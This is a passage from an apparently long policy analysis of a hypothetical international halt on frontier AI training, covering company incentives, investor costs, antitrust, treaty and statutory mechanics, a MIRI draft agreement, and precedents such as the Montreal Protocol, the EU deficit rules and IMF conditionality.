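Even partial industry support makes a leader more likely to stay in an agreement, because it reduces the blame B in the condition for staying, (1 − c)B < E + V. In the earlier table, an indifferent leader with cover of 0.5, blame of 10 and an exit cost of 3 left the agreement. If half the industry backed the halt and blame fell to 5, the leader would face only 2.5 after cover, less than the exit cost, and would stay. A leader therefore needs less of an excuse to stay in a conditional halt than the theory implies.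 The old assumption of a hostile industry still looks right for an open-ended halt, since no large AI company has asked for one.

### Why a company would want limits on itself

Laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, though all would do better if all stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that progress might soon require a slowdown that no laboratory could risk alone. OpenAI says that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.

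A small example with invented numbers shows when the dilemma arises. Two companies each earn 10 from their existing models. Training a new model costs K = 6 and brings in g = 4 of new business. A company that trains while its rival stops also takes t = 5 of the rival's sales. One company's result then depends on both choices:

| | Rival trains | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Company trains | 8 | 13 |
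| Company stops | 5 | 10 |

Each company earns more by training whatever the other does, so both train and earn 8, although both would earn 10 if they stopped. In general, when g < K, a company wants a rule that stops both, and when K < g + t, it cannot get the same result by stopping on its own. If new models brought in 8 instead of 4, each company would earn 12 when both train, and neither would want a rule.

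Much of K is the cost of chips and buildings, which a company cannot get back. If each company has already spent 4 of the 6, stopping now saves only 2. Counting from that point, both companies get 12 by training and 10 by stopping, so they no longer want a rule. As in the trade model, companies are easiest to persuade before they build.

Fear of an accident can renew companies' interest in a halt rule. If each training run carries an expected loss of 2 for both companies, because a disaster at either would hurt the whole industry, then training again leaves them with 8, while a joint halt leaves them with 10. Amodei reasons this way when he writes that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Executives who put the risk near zero would see no gain from a rule, and outsiders cannot easily tell which executives sincerely fear an accident.

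A halt rule would also give managers an excuse to stop. A chief executive who cancels a training run has to explain it to shareholders, much as a president has to explain a halt to companies, and "the law stopped us" is an easier explanation than "I was worried". Anthropic needs this excuse less than most firms because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' financial interest. But its shareholders can still sell, and its engineers with stock options can still leave for a rival whose shares are rising.

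Companies may also prefer a halt rule to the government interventions they already face. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities similar. Officials made these decisions case by case, affecting one American company at a time. A published trigger that applied to every developer would be easier to plan for.

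### What a halt would cost investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Shortly before the listing, Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was boasting of a total addressable market of $30 trillion, the amount it could sell if it won every potential customer. Its existing models will not get it far towards that figure, and much of the share price must therefore depend on growth from models it has not yet trained.

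Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced the six-week delay, and the shares closed up 15.9 percent, at $106.45. The rise is weak evidence that investors do not mind restraint, because the shares had traded for less than two weeks and had risen and fallen with those of other AI companies, as The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) notes. In the same essay, Amodei also asked Congress for limits on Anthropic's rivals and tighter controls on chip exports to China, and investors may have liked those requests more than they disliked the delay.

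The delay was also cheap compared with a halt. Suppose 70 percent of a company's value depends on future models, and investors discount later profits at 12 percent a year. If a halt stops everyone and only postpones those profits, six weeks costs just under 1 percent of the company's value and a year costs about 7.5 percent. An open-ended halt could cost the whole 70 percent. This example uses invented percentages and leaves out rent and interest on idle data centres, but it illustrates why shareholders could accept a six-week delay and strongly oppose an open-ended halt.

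Investors would care more about how a halt ends than whether it happens. Under Amodei's proposal, a company can end a halt by improving its safeguards, so shareholders can estimate how long it will last and pay to shorten it. If a halt ended only when the United States and China both agreed, shareholders would have to guess its length. The length of Amodei's own delay is also somewhat uncertain, since he said Anthropic would extend it if he was not satisfied by January, but Anthropic decides when it ends.

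Timing also affects the managers' excuse. US law requires a company's prospectus, the document that offers its shares to the public, to warn of material risks. A company that names a government-ordered halt among them can point to the warning if shareholders later complain. One that went public without such a warning would have reason to lobby against a halt, if only to avoid lawsuits. If a government announces early that it is considering a halt rule, companies can include the warning and investors can pay less for the shares.

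### The charge of entrenchment

Critics see self-interest in this. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one reading of the September essay, though he chose to take Amodei's worries at face value. Karpf granted that the concern might be genuine but objected that the company winning the race should not set its pace. After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that when rules target laboratories with large legal teams, those incumbents end up writing the rules and shutting others out. He added that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

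Anthropic's conduct partly answers the first charge. Beyond the delay, it held back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and it began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and related work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These steps go further than publicity alone would require. However, smaller-scale research continued, which will recover some of the lost time.

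Le Pogam's charge is harder to dismiss, and its strength depends on what triggers the halt. A fixed cap on computing power would entrench the leaders, because a company that had trained above the cap before the rule began could keep selling that model while no challenger could build its equal. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would instead slow whoever is ahead and let followers train freely until they catch up. Amodei also asks for two things that an incumbent who only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm even when they comply, as quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

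Some companies oppose limits by continuing to release models. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and Freedom Bunker quotes a critic who contrasted Google's progress with Amodei's call for government to stop AI from improving itself. According to Alberto, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had publicly supported Amodei's September proposal. Anyone designing a halt rule should give Google's release schedule more weight than Hassabis's statement.

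### Antitrust

The companies could not simply agree to stop together. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is a standard example. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent a coordinated pause of the kind Anthropic had recently raised in an essay. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that even the risk of scrutiny may deter plainly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing. Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

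David Sacks, the venture investor who had advised Trump on AI, answered that companies may slow down if they like but should expect no antitrust waiver. A serious argument for his position is that cartels also hold back supply and claim a public purpose, so officials who had granted a waiver would struggle to tell a safety pause from an agreement to stop competing. The Mercatus Center, a research institute, told the antitrust agencies in a comment that the central question is whether a collaboration harms consumers by restricting output, coordinating prices, excluding rivals or suppressing innovation. Sharing test results would usually be acceptable by that standard, but a joint halt restricts output by design.

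Sacks's answer leaves each company free to stop alone, which is expensive in the example above. It also strengthens the companies' interest in a halt rule. When a government orders every developer to stop, the companies need no antitrust waiver, because they are obeying a law and have made no agreement with each other. American law also generally protects competitors who lobby together for legislation. The antitrust problem applies to the standards among laboratories that OpenAI prefers, but not to the statute that Anthropic prefers.

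### DuPont and the ozone treaty

An industry has come to accept international limits before. Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams, solvents and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but most European governments did not. In 1980 American producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist further national rules. DuPont, the largest producer, mostly stopped looking for substitutes at about the same time, when regulation seemed less likely.

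In September 1986 the Alliance endorsed an international limit on the growth of CFC production, and DuPont followed within weeks. Both still opposed limits that applied only in the United States. British researchers had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and an environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency to force it to regulate CFCs. A settlement obliged the agency to decide on a timetable. American producers could no longer count on avoiding regulation, so they were choosing between an American rule, under which European and Japanese producers would take their customers, and an international one that restricted those rivals too.

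Substitutes made the international rule easier for DuPont to accept. The company said in 1986 that it could supply alternatives in volume in roughly five years, but only if regulation or the market gave customers a reason to buy them. The alternatives cost several times as much as CFCs, so customers had little reason to switch while CFCs remained cheap and legal. A limit would make CFCs scarce and create a market for replacements, which only companies with large research departments could develop. CFCs also brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue.

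In 1986 DuPont had no finished substitute for CFCs, and it asked only for a cap on growth. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 went further. It required a freeze and then a 50 percent cut by the end of the 1990s, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman was still telling three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a scientific panel found ozone losses beyond Antarctica, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The threat of a national rule seems to explain why DuPont wanted a treaty in 1986, but the prospect of substitutes better explains why it did not fight the treaty once the cuts became deep.

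### Whether AI firms have an equivalent

The US government has already suspended or delayed models from American AI companies, and legislators are asking for more restrictions. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar has joined Sanders in proposing a ban on superintelligence. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A year-long halt in the US alone would probably use up that lead. An American company that expects limits therefore has the same reason as DuPont to want them to cover its foreign competitors.

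AI companies mostly lack a substitute for the more capable models that a halt would prevent. DuPont could replace CFCs with a chemical that cooled the same refrigerator, and charge more for it. A safer AI model of the same ability does not replace a better one for a customer who wanted more ability. During a halt, companies could still sell cheaper access to existing models, software built around them, and tools for monitoring AI agents or finding security flaws. Those businesses might grow quickly, since many customers have not yet used what current models can do, but they would still have to replace the growth that investors paid for.

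Companies also differ widely in how much they depend on the restricted product. Anthropic and OpenAI earn almost all their income from their models, so a halt would affect everything they do. Google is closer to DuPont, because it would still have income from advertising and cloud services. But its run of releases in the autumn suggests that a company can afford a halt and still not want one. DuPont had a product that stood to gain from the limits, and Google has no obvious equivalent.

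A halt rule could create a substitute if companies could sell the means of ending the halt. Under a clause like Amodei's, which lifts the block when safeguards match capability, the company that first develops good methods of alignment or monitoring could resume training earlier and might license those methods to others. Laboratories with strong safety research would then have a stake in the rule like DuPont's stake in its new chemicals. They would also have a reason to press for a test that their own methods pass, so the entrenchment charge would apply here too. A rule that ends only on a fixed date or by a diplomatic vote would not reward safety research in this way.

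### Defend, accept or lobby for exit

Companies' statements in 2026 are a poor guide to how they would behave eight months into a halt. Better predictors would be what each company would earn while training stopped, whether the halt would also stop the rival it fears most, and what limits it would face without the rule.

| Likely response | Earnings during a halt | Main rival | Without the rule |
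|---|---|---|---|
| Defend the rule | High, from existing models or from safeguards it can sell | The halt stops it, and inspectors can confirm this | The government would probably restrict the company anyway |
| Accept it | Mostly from other business | The halt stops it, or it matters little | Limits are possible |
| Lobby for exit | Low, with idle data centres and debts | It keeps training, or the halt leaves it permanently ahead | The company expects few limits |

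Anthropic at the end of 2026 comes closest to the first row, if the halt is conditional and covers the other leading laboratories. OpenAI has similar interests but has not asked for a law, so a government should expect it to argue over who judges the thresholds. Google probably belongs in the second row, whatever it says in public. A young laboratory that has raised money on the promise of overtaking the leaders belongs in the third. So do companies that sell chips for training, unless demand for running existing models makes up for the lost sales. Start-ups that build products on other companies' models are harder to classify, because a halt would spare them from competing with a stronger general model but would also prevent them from building on one.

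A company can move between rows during a halt. The leader that defended the rule in the first month will have idle chips by the sixth, and if reports of a secret Chinese training run circulate, it may be asking for an exemption by the seventh. A company whose safeguards pass the test early could move the other way, because it would want the halt to continue for everyone else. The contracts companies sign can give a government some advance indication of how they will behave. A company that expects to live with a halt will negotiate the right to cancel or resell computing capacity if a halt is triggered, whereas one that has bought years of capacity without that right probably expects the government to give way.

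## Drafting a rule that the government cannot quietly switch off

The drafting of a halt rule partly determines whether companies are right to expect their government to give way, because the government can do so at many points between the first warning sign and a data centre going idle. Each of those points also weakens the leader's excuse, since a leader who could easily have prevented a halt cannot claim that foreigners imposed it.

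### From a warning sign to an idle data centre

Suppose the United States, China and the European Union have agreed to a halt rule with a capability trigger. Once any model completes a month-long AI research project without human help, every member must stop training runs above a set size for six months. An outside evaluator at a California laboratory then watches a half-trained model finish two of three such projects.

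The evaluator first has to turn this into an agreed measurement. The company can slow the work by withholding the latest version of the model. It can also argue that two out of three is a failure, or that the model had human help because an engineer restarted a server. If the model belongs to the military, officials can keep the evaluator out altogether.

Someone then has to declare that the model has met the condition. An American cabinet secretary with this job could delay the declaration by asking for a second study. An international body might have to vote first, and the United States or China might have a veto.

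The declaration has to create an international obligation, and the strength of that obligation depends largely on the verb. A government that must "consult" about a halt can comply by holding one meeting. Even a government that must stop can accept the finding but dispute what it covers, for example by claiming that the rule never applied to military runs.

The government also needs domestic legal authority over the company, because otherwise a president can only ask it to stop. Even with that authority, an official still has to sign an order that names the training runs and sets a date, and ninety days to wind down might be long enough for the company to finish them. An exemption for safety research could cover much of what a laboratory does.

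The rule can still fail at the last stage, enforcement. A company ordered to halt can sue, and a judge can suspend the order until the case ends. The agency can ignore its inspectors' reports, or Congress can decline to fund inspectors.

If each of the six steps had a 90 percent chance of going through, independently of the others, the halt would take effect 53 percent of the time. But the chances are linked, because one president appoints the secretary, instructs the diplomats and directs the government's lawyers. An unwilling president can block the halt at the step where a refusal will attract the least attention, usually by not running a test or not imposing a fine. Taking steps out of the president's hands provides better political cover, but it gives someone else the power to refuse, such as a judge, a senator or a Chinese inspector.

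### How the United States would join

An American president can join a halt rule by treaty, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so a united party would still need 11 Republicans if everyone voted. A congressional-executive agreement, the form used for the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993, needs only ordinary majorities in both houses. In practice, it also takes 60 senators to end debate, unless Congress has set up a faster procedure in advance. The president can sign a sole executive agreement alone, relying on the constitution or existing statutes.

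A 1961 arms control statute restricts the president's choice by requiring a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that would oblige the United States to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way. A halt that covered military models would probably fall under this requirement.

Even a treaty that the Senate has approved may give the government no power over a company. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to review the cases of José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, and 50 other Mexicans, because the authorities had not told them that they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the US Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's instruction bound Texas. Under the UN Charter each member "undertakes to comply" with the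 international court's decisions, which the justices read as a promise of future political action that judges could not enforce on their own. Texas executed Medellín that August, so the United States broke an obligation that its president had tried to keep.

A halt rule in which each party "undertakes to prevent" large training runs would have the same weakness. Drafters could try to make it directly enforceable, but American lawyers generally hold that a treaty cannot create crimes or spend money by itself. A halt would probably have to do both, so Congress would have to pass a statute. Congress took about eighteen months to pass one for the Chemical Weapons Convention after the Senate approved the treaty in April 1997. That law lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility on national security grounds, a veto the convention does not contain. A congressional committee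 could put the same provision into a law on AI inspections.

### What the executive can already do

No current statute plainly lets the executive stop a training run in the United States. The nearest precedent is the export-control directive that led to the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive, which the company received on 12 June, barred any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using the two models.

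The government needed no vote or published finding to issue the order, but the order restricted only foreigners' access to released models. A similar order aimed at a training run could keep foreign staff off the project while American staff continued it. Losing the foreign staff would badly hurt most laboratories.

The directive also did not protect the president politically. It gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company objected in public. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reports that Anthropic wanted any power to block models to be exercised through a transparent "statutory process". It also reports that the order followed a dispute over military uses of the company's models, in which the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned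 that officials must insulate such decisions from "impulse and political favoritism". People suspect a grudge when the same administration supplies the evidence, makes the finding and issues the order.

Other statutes offer less. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress renews periodically, lets presidents put defence orders first and allocate scarce materials. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers report very large training runs, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Lawyers could argue that the power to allocate chips includes the power to take them away from training, but no court has tested this. Emergency economic powers apply to transactions with a foreign interest, so they would do little to stop an American company using its own chips. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress,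 and a president who stretched an old statute to halt AI could expect a similar legal challenge. Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

Bills in Congress would fill part of the gap. H.R. 9917 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others. It would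 therefore not cover a model still in training, like the one in the imagined case, or the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

Penalties for defying an emergency order under H.R. 9917 would reach $20 million a day. That is about fifteen times the daily income of the smallest operator the bill covers, but a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from a system would take in more each day than it paid.

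The superintelligence bills that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, come closer to a halt. As The Standard describes the House version, nobody could train a system using 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its safety rules. The length of the pause would depend on whoever controlled the department's budget and appointments. A president could shorten it by filling posts quickly or prolong it by leaving them empty.

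Even a good statute would leave enforcement to officials. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision to take no enforcement action. If a future administration ignored an illegal training run, a citizen who asked a court to compel action would usually lose, unless Congress had spelled out when the agency must act.

### Who can take the country out

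President Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued him. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who has the power to withdraw from a treaty. Four justices considered it a political question for the other branches, and a fifth thought the suit had come too early because Congress had not formally opposed the president. Presidents have since withdrawn from treaties on their own, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump did from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has ruled on that limit.

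A president who withdraws from a treaty does not repeal the statute that implements it. If Congress banned large training runs without mentioning the agreement, companies would remain bound until Congress changed the law. Legislators would probably prefer a ban that lasts only while the agreement is in force, because otherwise American companies might still be barred from large training runs after China had resumed them. But the president could then end the domestic ban by notifying the other parties that the United States was withdrawing.

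### The same steps in Brussels and Beijing

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can already require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market. But the act largely exempts research and development before release, so it gives no clear power to stop a training run. National security remains each member state's own responsibility, so even a regional parliament might delay a halt rule, as Wallonia, a Belgian region of about 3.6 million people, delayed the signing of a trade agreement with Canada in October 2016. Once the EU has joined an agreement, though, its courts can hold a member state to it. In *Medellín*, no American court made Texas comply with the international ruling that Bush wanted it to follow.

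China has fewer institutions that could formally block a halt. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress both ratifies treaties and passes laws, so one meeting could create the obligation and the authority to carry it out. Chinese rules on generative AI, like the European ones, mainly govern services offered to the public. But if the leadership chose not to apply a halt, no Chinese court would overrule it, and a company that stood to gain would have no reason to report the decision. The government would most likely refuse at the measurement stage, where foreigners could not see it, so other governments have a strong reason to insist on their own inspectors.

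### A draft with the halt already on

The most detailed draft of a halt rule comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban all training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's extra duties begin. It would limit further training of existing models to 10^23 operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

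DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would cover runs of a size that companies have already completed. The halt therefore starts when the agreement does, so nobody has to declare a trigger later or argue over whether two projects out of three count. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they settle for limiting computing power because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

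Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, into declared facilities so that the limits could be measured. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10^24.

An Executive Council, at first made up only of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Either country could veto the decisions of the technical body that manages the inspections. A run that needs approval could go ahead only if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both agreed in writing, so neither government could favour its own company alone. If anyone discovered a run above the limits, the government would have to stop it, and only the technical body could let it resume. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten the limits immediately,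 but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Council's consent.

Consensus has the opposite effect when the United States or China is under suspicion. Inspectors could enter a suspected secret site only if the whole Council agreed, and the Council would also decide whether anyone had broken the agreement. Either country could therefore block a finding against itself. The penalties, which include sanctions and surrendering hardware, would work against a smaller member but not against the two countries that do most of the frontier training.

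For those two, the draft relies on what it calls Protective Actions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a dangerous project could sabotage it with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre, and the Council would review the action afterwards. No vote can prevent this, but it is not automatic, because a leader would have to decide to attack a nuclear power. A country that leaves faces the same threat and must also give up or disable its large chip clusters.

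The draft relies on each government to ban the runs, empower an agency and pass any laws it needs. In the United States, these promises would be like the one in *Medellín*, which courts could not enforce without legislation from Congress. If Congress did not act, no one would have authority over a reluctant company when the 120-day deadline passed. Scher and colleagues cite the chemical weapons law as a precedent for imposing treaty limits on private industry, but that law took more than four times as long as the draft allows.

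Their draft works most automatically in preventing a training run and least automatically in punishing a government that allows one. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they outline stages that begin with a joint declaration by the two heads of state. They expect the halt to last for decades if necessary, and no large AI company has supported such an open-ended halt.

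### Treaties prepared before a crisis

If the political will came, it would probably come suddenly. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the British policy institute Chatham House, argues that binding agreements on AI may become possible only after a disaster, when short deadlines weaken the vetoes that normally block them. The paper cites Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis, each of which led to international rules on risks that experts had long understood. It also finds that governments respond better to disasters when institutions and monitoring already exist.

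They therefore want governments to prepare treaty texts in modules that negotiators can adopt quickly, with agreed red lines for unacceptable risks. AI safety institutes would have formal powers to respond to a crisis, and governments would give themselves emergency powers that take effect under preset conditions. These steps would deal with measurement, declaration and domestic authority before a crisis.

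In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht disputes that agreements made in advance will hold. He argues that the United States needs little from other countries to regulate AI, that governments disagree about how much AI matters, and that any compromise they reached would reopen each time one of them changed its mind. He points to the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law on a marginal subject. Once heads of government took an interest, they distrusted the compromises their advisers had reached, and the act nearly failed. In his account, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the Americans had little need for more ships.

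Leicht still wants narrow, modular drafts ready for a crisis meeting, so he and the Chatham House researchers disagree less about the texts than about whether governments should agree on anything beforehand. His objection to agreeing early is strong for red lines, because a government that accepts a limit before a crisis can reject it once it learns what the limit requires it to give up. The objection is weaker for emergency powers, which a legislature can pass without foreign agreement. But those powers do little for a leader who needs political cover, because using them is plainly the leader's own choice.

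Some critics welcome the lack of political backing. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that it would be foolish for the United States to "tie its own hands" because governments cheat when their security is at stake and authoritarian rivals would use the agreement to catch up. Their argument is strongest against a strict rule with poor inspection, which would bind only honest members. It is weaker against a draft like Scher and colleagues', in which American inspectors could refuse to approve a Chinese training run.

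### The deficit rule that ministers suspended

The EU's Stability and Growth Pact shows what can happen to a rule that had political backing when governments adopted it. The 1997 pact was meant to keep budget deficits below 3 percent of national income. The German finance minister, Theo Waigel, had wanted automatic fines, but other governments, including France, insisted that ministers keep the decision. The compromise gave finance ministers a vote at each stage.

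Compliance was far easier to measure than it would be for AI, since the EU has a statistical office and the deficit limit is a single number. Germany and France both exceeded the limit in 2002, and the ministers told them to correct their deficits by 2004. By autumn 2003 the European Commission had concluded that neither would. It offered each country another year but asked the ministers to issue a formal notice, the last stage before sanctions.

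Adopting the proposals needed two-thirds of the weighted votes, excluding those of the country concerned. On 25 November 2003, France could vote on Germany's case and Germany on France's, and the proposals failed. The ministers then adopted conclusions that put the procedure on hold and recorded the two governments' promises to reduce their deficits. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain opposed the conclusions.

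The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the conclusions because the ministers could not replace the agreed procedure with one of their own. But it refused to review the failed vote itself, since that vote had produced no decision to annul. If the ministers had not also put their suspension of the rule in writing, the court would have had nothing to strike down.

A 2011 reform of fines for countries that use the euro moved the veto from the ministers to the Commission. A fine proposed by the Commission now stood unless a qualified majority of ministers rejected it within ten days, so allies of the accused country could no longer block it by abstaining. In May 2016 Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, was asked why France kept receiving leniency and replied, "because it is France." That July the ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not taken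 effective action to reduce their deficits, which obliged the Commission to propose a fine. It proposed a fine of zero, and the ministers accepted.

In the first 25 years of the EU's Stability and Growth Pact, no country paid a fine for an excessive deficit. Officials found it easier to punish false reporting, and Spain in 2015 and Austria in 2018 paid small fines because regional authorities had misreported their figures.

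The EU's Stability and Growth Pact may still have had some effect. Every country that came under its excessive deficit procedure during the debt crisis had left the procedure by 2019, though economic recovery and pressure from bond markets also contributed. An AI halt rule has less room for late compliance, because a government that misses a deficit target can meet it two years later, but a company that finishes a forbidden training run keeps the model.

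### One clause, written twice

A loose halt clause might read, "If the technical body reports that a model may have reached a listed capability, the parties shall consult promptly and take appropriate measures, consistent with national law, to suspend training of comparable models."

A strict version could read: "When two designated laboratories record a listed capability, the technical body shall publish the result within 72 hours. From that moment each party's law shall prohibit training runs above 10^25 operations for 180 days, unless two-thirds of the parties vote to end the prohibition sooner. No state may become a party until its law contains this prohibition."

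| Step | Who can delay or refuse under the loose clause | Who can delay or refuse under the strict clause |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The company, or any government that doubts the report | The company, by withholding the model |
| Declaration | Governments, by asking for more evidence | Nobody once two laboratories agree |
| International obligation | Any government that finds milder measures "appropriate" | Only two-thirds of the parties together |
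| Domestic authority | The legislature, by passing no law | The legislature, but only before joining |
| Order to the firm | The official who decides which models are "comparable" | Nobody, since the ban applies without an order |
| Enforcement | The agency and the courts | The agency and the courts |

The words "appropriate" and "consistent with national law" let a government opt out of the loose clause without saying so. A government with no law on training runs could take no measures and still claim to comply. Under the strict clause, a legislature that refuses does so before the country joins, so the other members never rely on a promise the country cannot keep.

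Drafters could narrow the remaining gaps in the strict clause by treating a company's refusal to hand over a model as a positive result and by requiring each member's law to let rival companies sue over an illegal run. Allowing these lawsuits would reduce the harm from an idle agency, because a company that had stopped its own training would have a strong reason to sue.

The strict clause would attract fewer signatures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step where someone can refuse has an 80 percent chance of going through. The loose clause has six such steps and so works 26 percent of the time, while the strict one has only two once a country has joined and works 64 percent of the time. If the strict clause attracted countries with 60 percent of frontier training and the loose one countries with 95 percent, the strict clause would still stop more of that training on average, 38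 percent compared with 25 percent.

The main danger, which that average does not show, is that the missing 40 percent belongs to China or the United States. Members would not halt training for long while the absent power continued. A strict clause should therefore enter into force only once both countries have joined, even if that means it never takes effect.

Shortening the automatic part of the halt would probably win more signatures than weakening it. Sixty days is not much longer than the six-week delay that Anthropic imposed on itself without frightening its investors. If the halt then continued only with a vote, a reluctant government could block the extension by abstaining, as the finance ministers could before 2011. If it continued unless two-thirds of the members voted to end it, abstaining would no longer stop it, but governments would see that they were agreeing to a halt that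 might last for years.

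## Whether the public and investors accept the excuse

A strict halt clause lets a leader blame the rule, but it provides cover only if people at home then blame the leader less. The earlier examples used an invented figure of 0.5 for cover. Researchers have tested whether the same excuse works for governments that borrow from the International Monetary Fund and for members of the European Union, and most of their results suggest a much smaller figure.

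### What governments want from IMF conditions

The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble on condition that they carry out reforms, often spending cuts and tax rises. In a 2003 book, the political scientist James Vreeland argued that some governments want the conditions as well as the money. Tanzania wanted a loan with weak conditions in 1976, and both a loan and conditions in 1986. Uruguay did not need a loan in 1990 but signed an IMF agreement only for the conditions.

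Vreeland argues that reforming presidents often face veto players, people or bodies that can block a policy. Once the president has signed, a legislature that rejects the reforms also rejects the IMF, and the country may lose loans and its creditors' confidence. Vreeland (2004) added that presidents who face more veto players are more likely to turn to the IMF, but that the IMF is less likely to conclude agreements with them because the veto players can still stop the reforms. A halt rule would have the same problem, since other governments would have least reason to trust the commitments of the leaders who most need outside pressure.

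An international halt agreement could put pressure on legislators even if no voter changed their mind about whom to blame. If Congress refused to enforce the halt, China would be free to resume training, and some legislators might vote for enforcement to avoid that. This would not shield the president from blame. Governments may invite IMF conditions for the same reason, so the fact that they do is weak evidence that the public excuses them.

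### Whether leaders who signed kept their jobs

Dreher (2004), in *The Influence of IMF Programs on the Re-election of Debtor Governments*, used data on 96 countries from 1976 to 1997. Governments that signed an IMF agreement in the six months before an election were more likely to win when growth was low, and less likely to win when growth was high. In his model, politicians may avoid such agreements before elections to look competent. In a slump, voters can already see that the economy is in trouble, so signing may look like an attempt to deal with it.

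If voters judge a halt in the same way, a leader might lose little support by halting after a visible accident. But if a laboratory result prompted the halt during an economic boom, voters could see the damage as the leader's choice.

In a 2006 chapter, Smith and Vreeland tested the scapegoat idea by examining leaders' survival in office. They concluded that the effect of an IMF programme depends on the country's political institutions and the circumstances in which the leader sought it. Williams extended their theory in 2012 but disagreed with them about autocrats. He found that authoritarian leaders are more likely to sign IMF agreements, even after allowing for economic performance, and that they stay in office longer afterwards because they hold power more firmly. Democratic leaders are more willing to face a crisis without the IMF.

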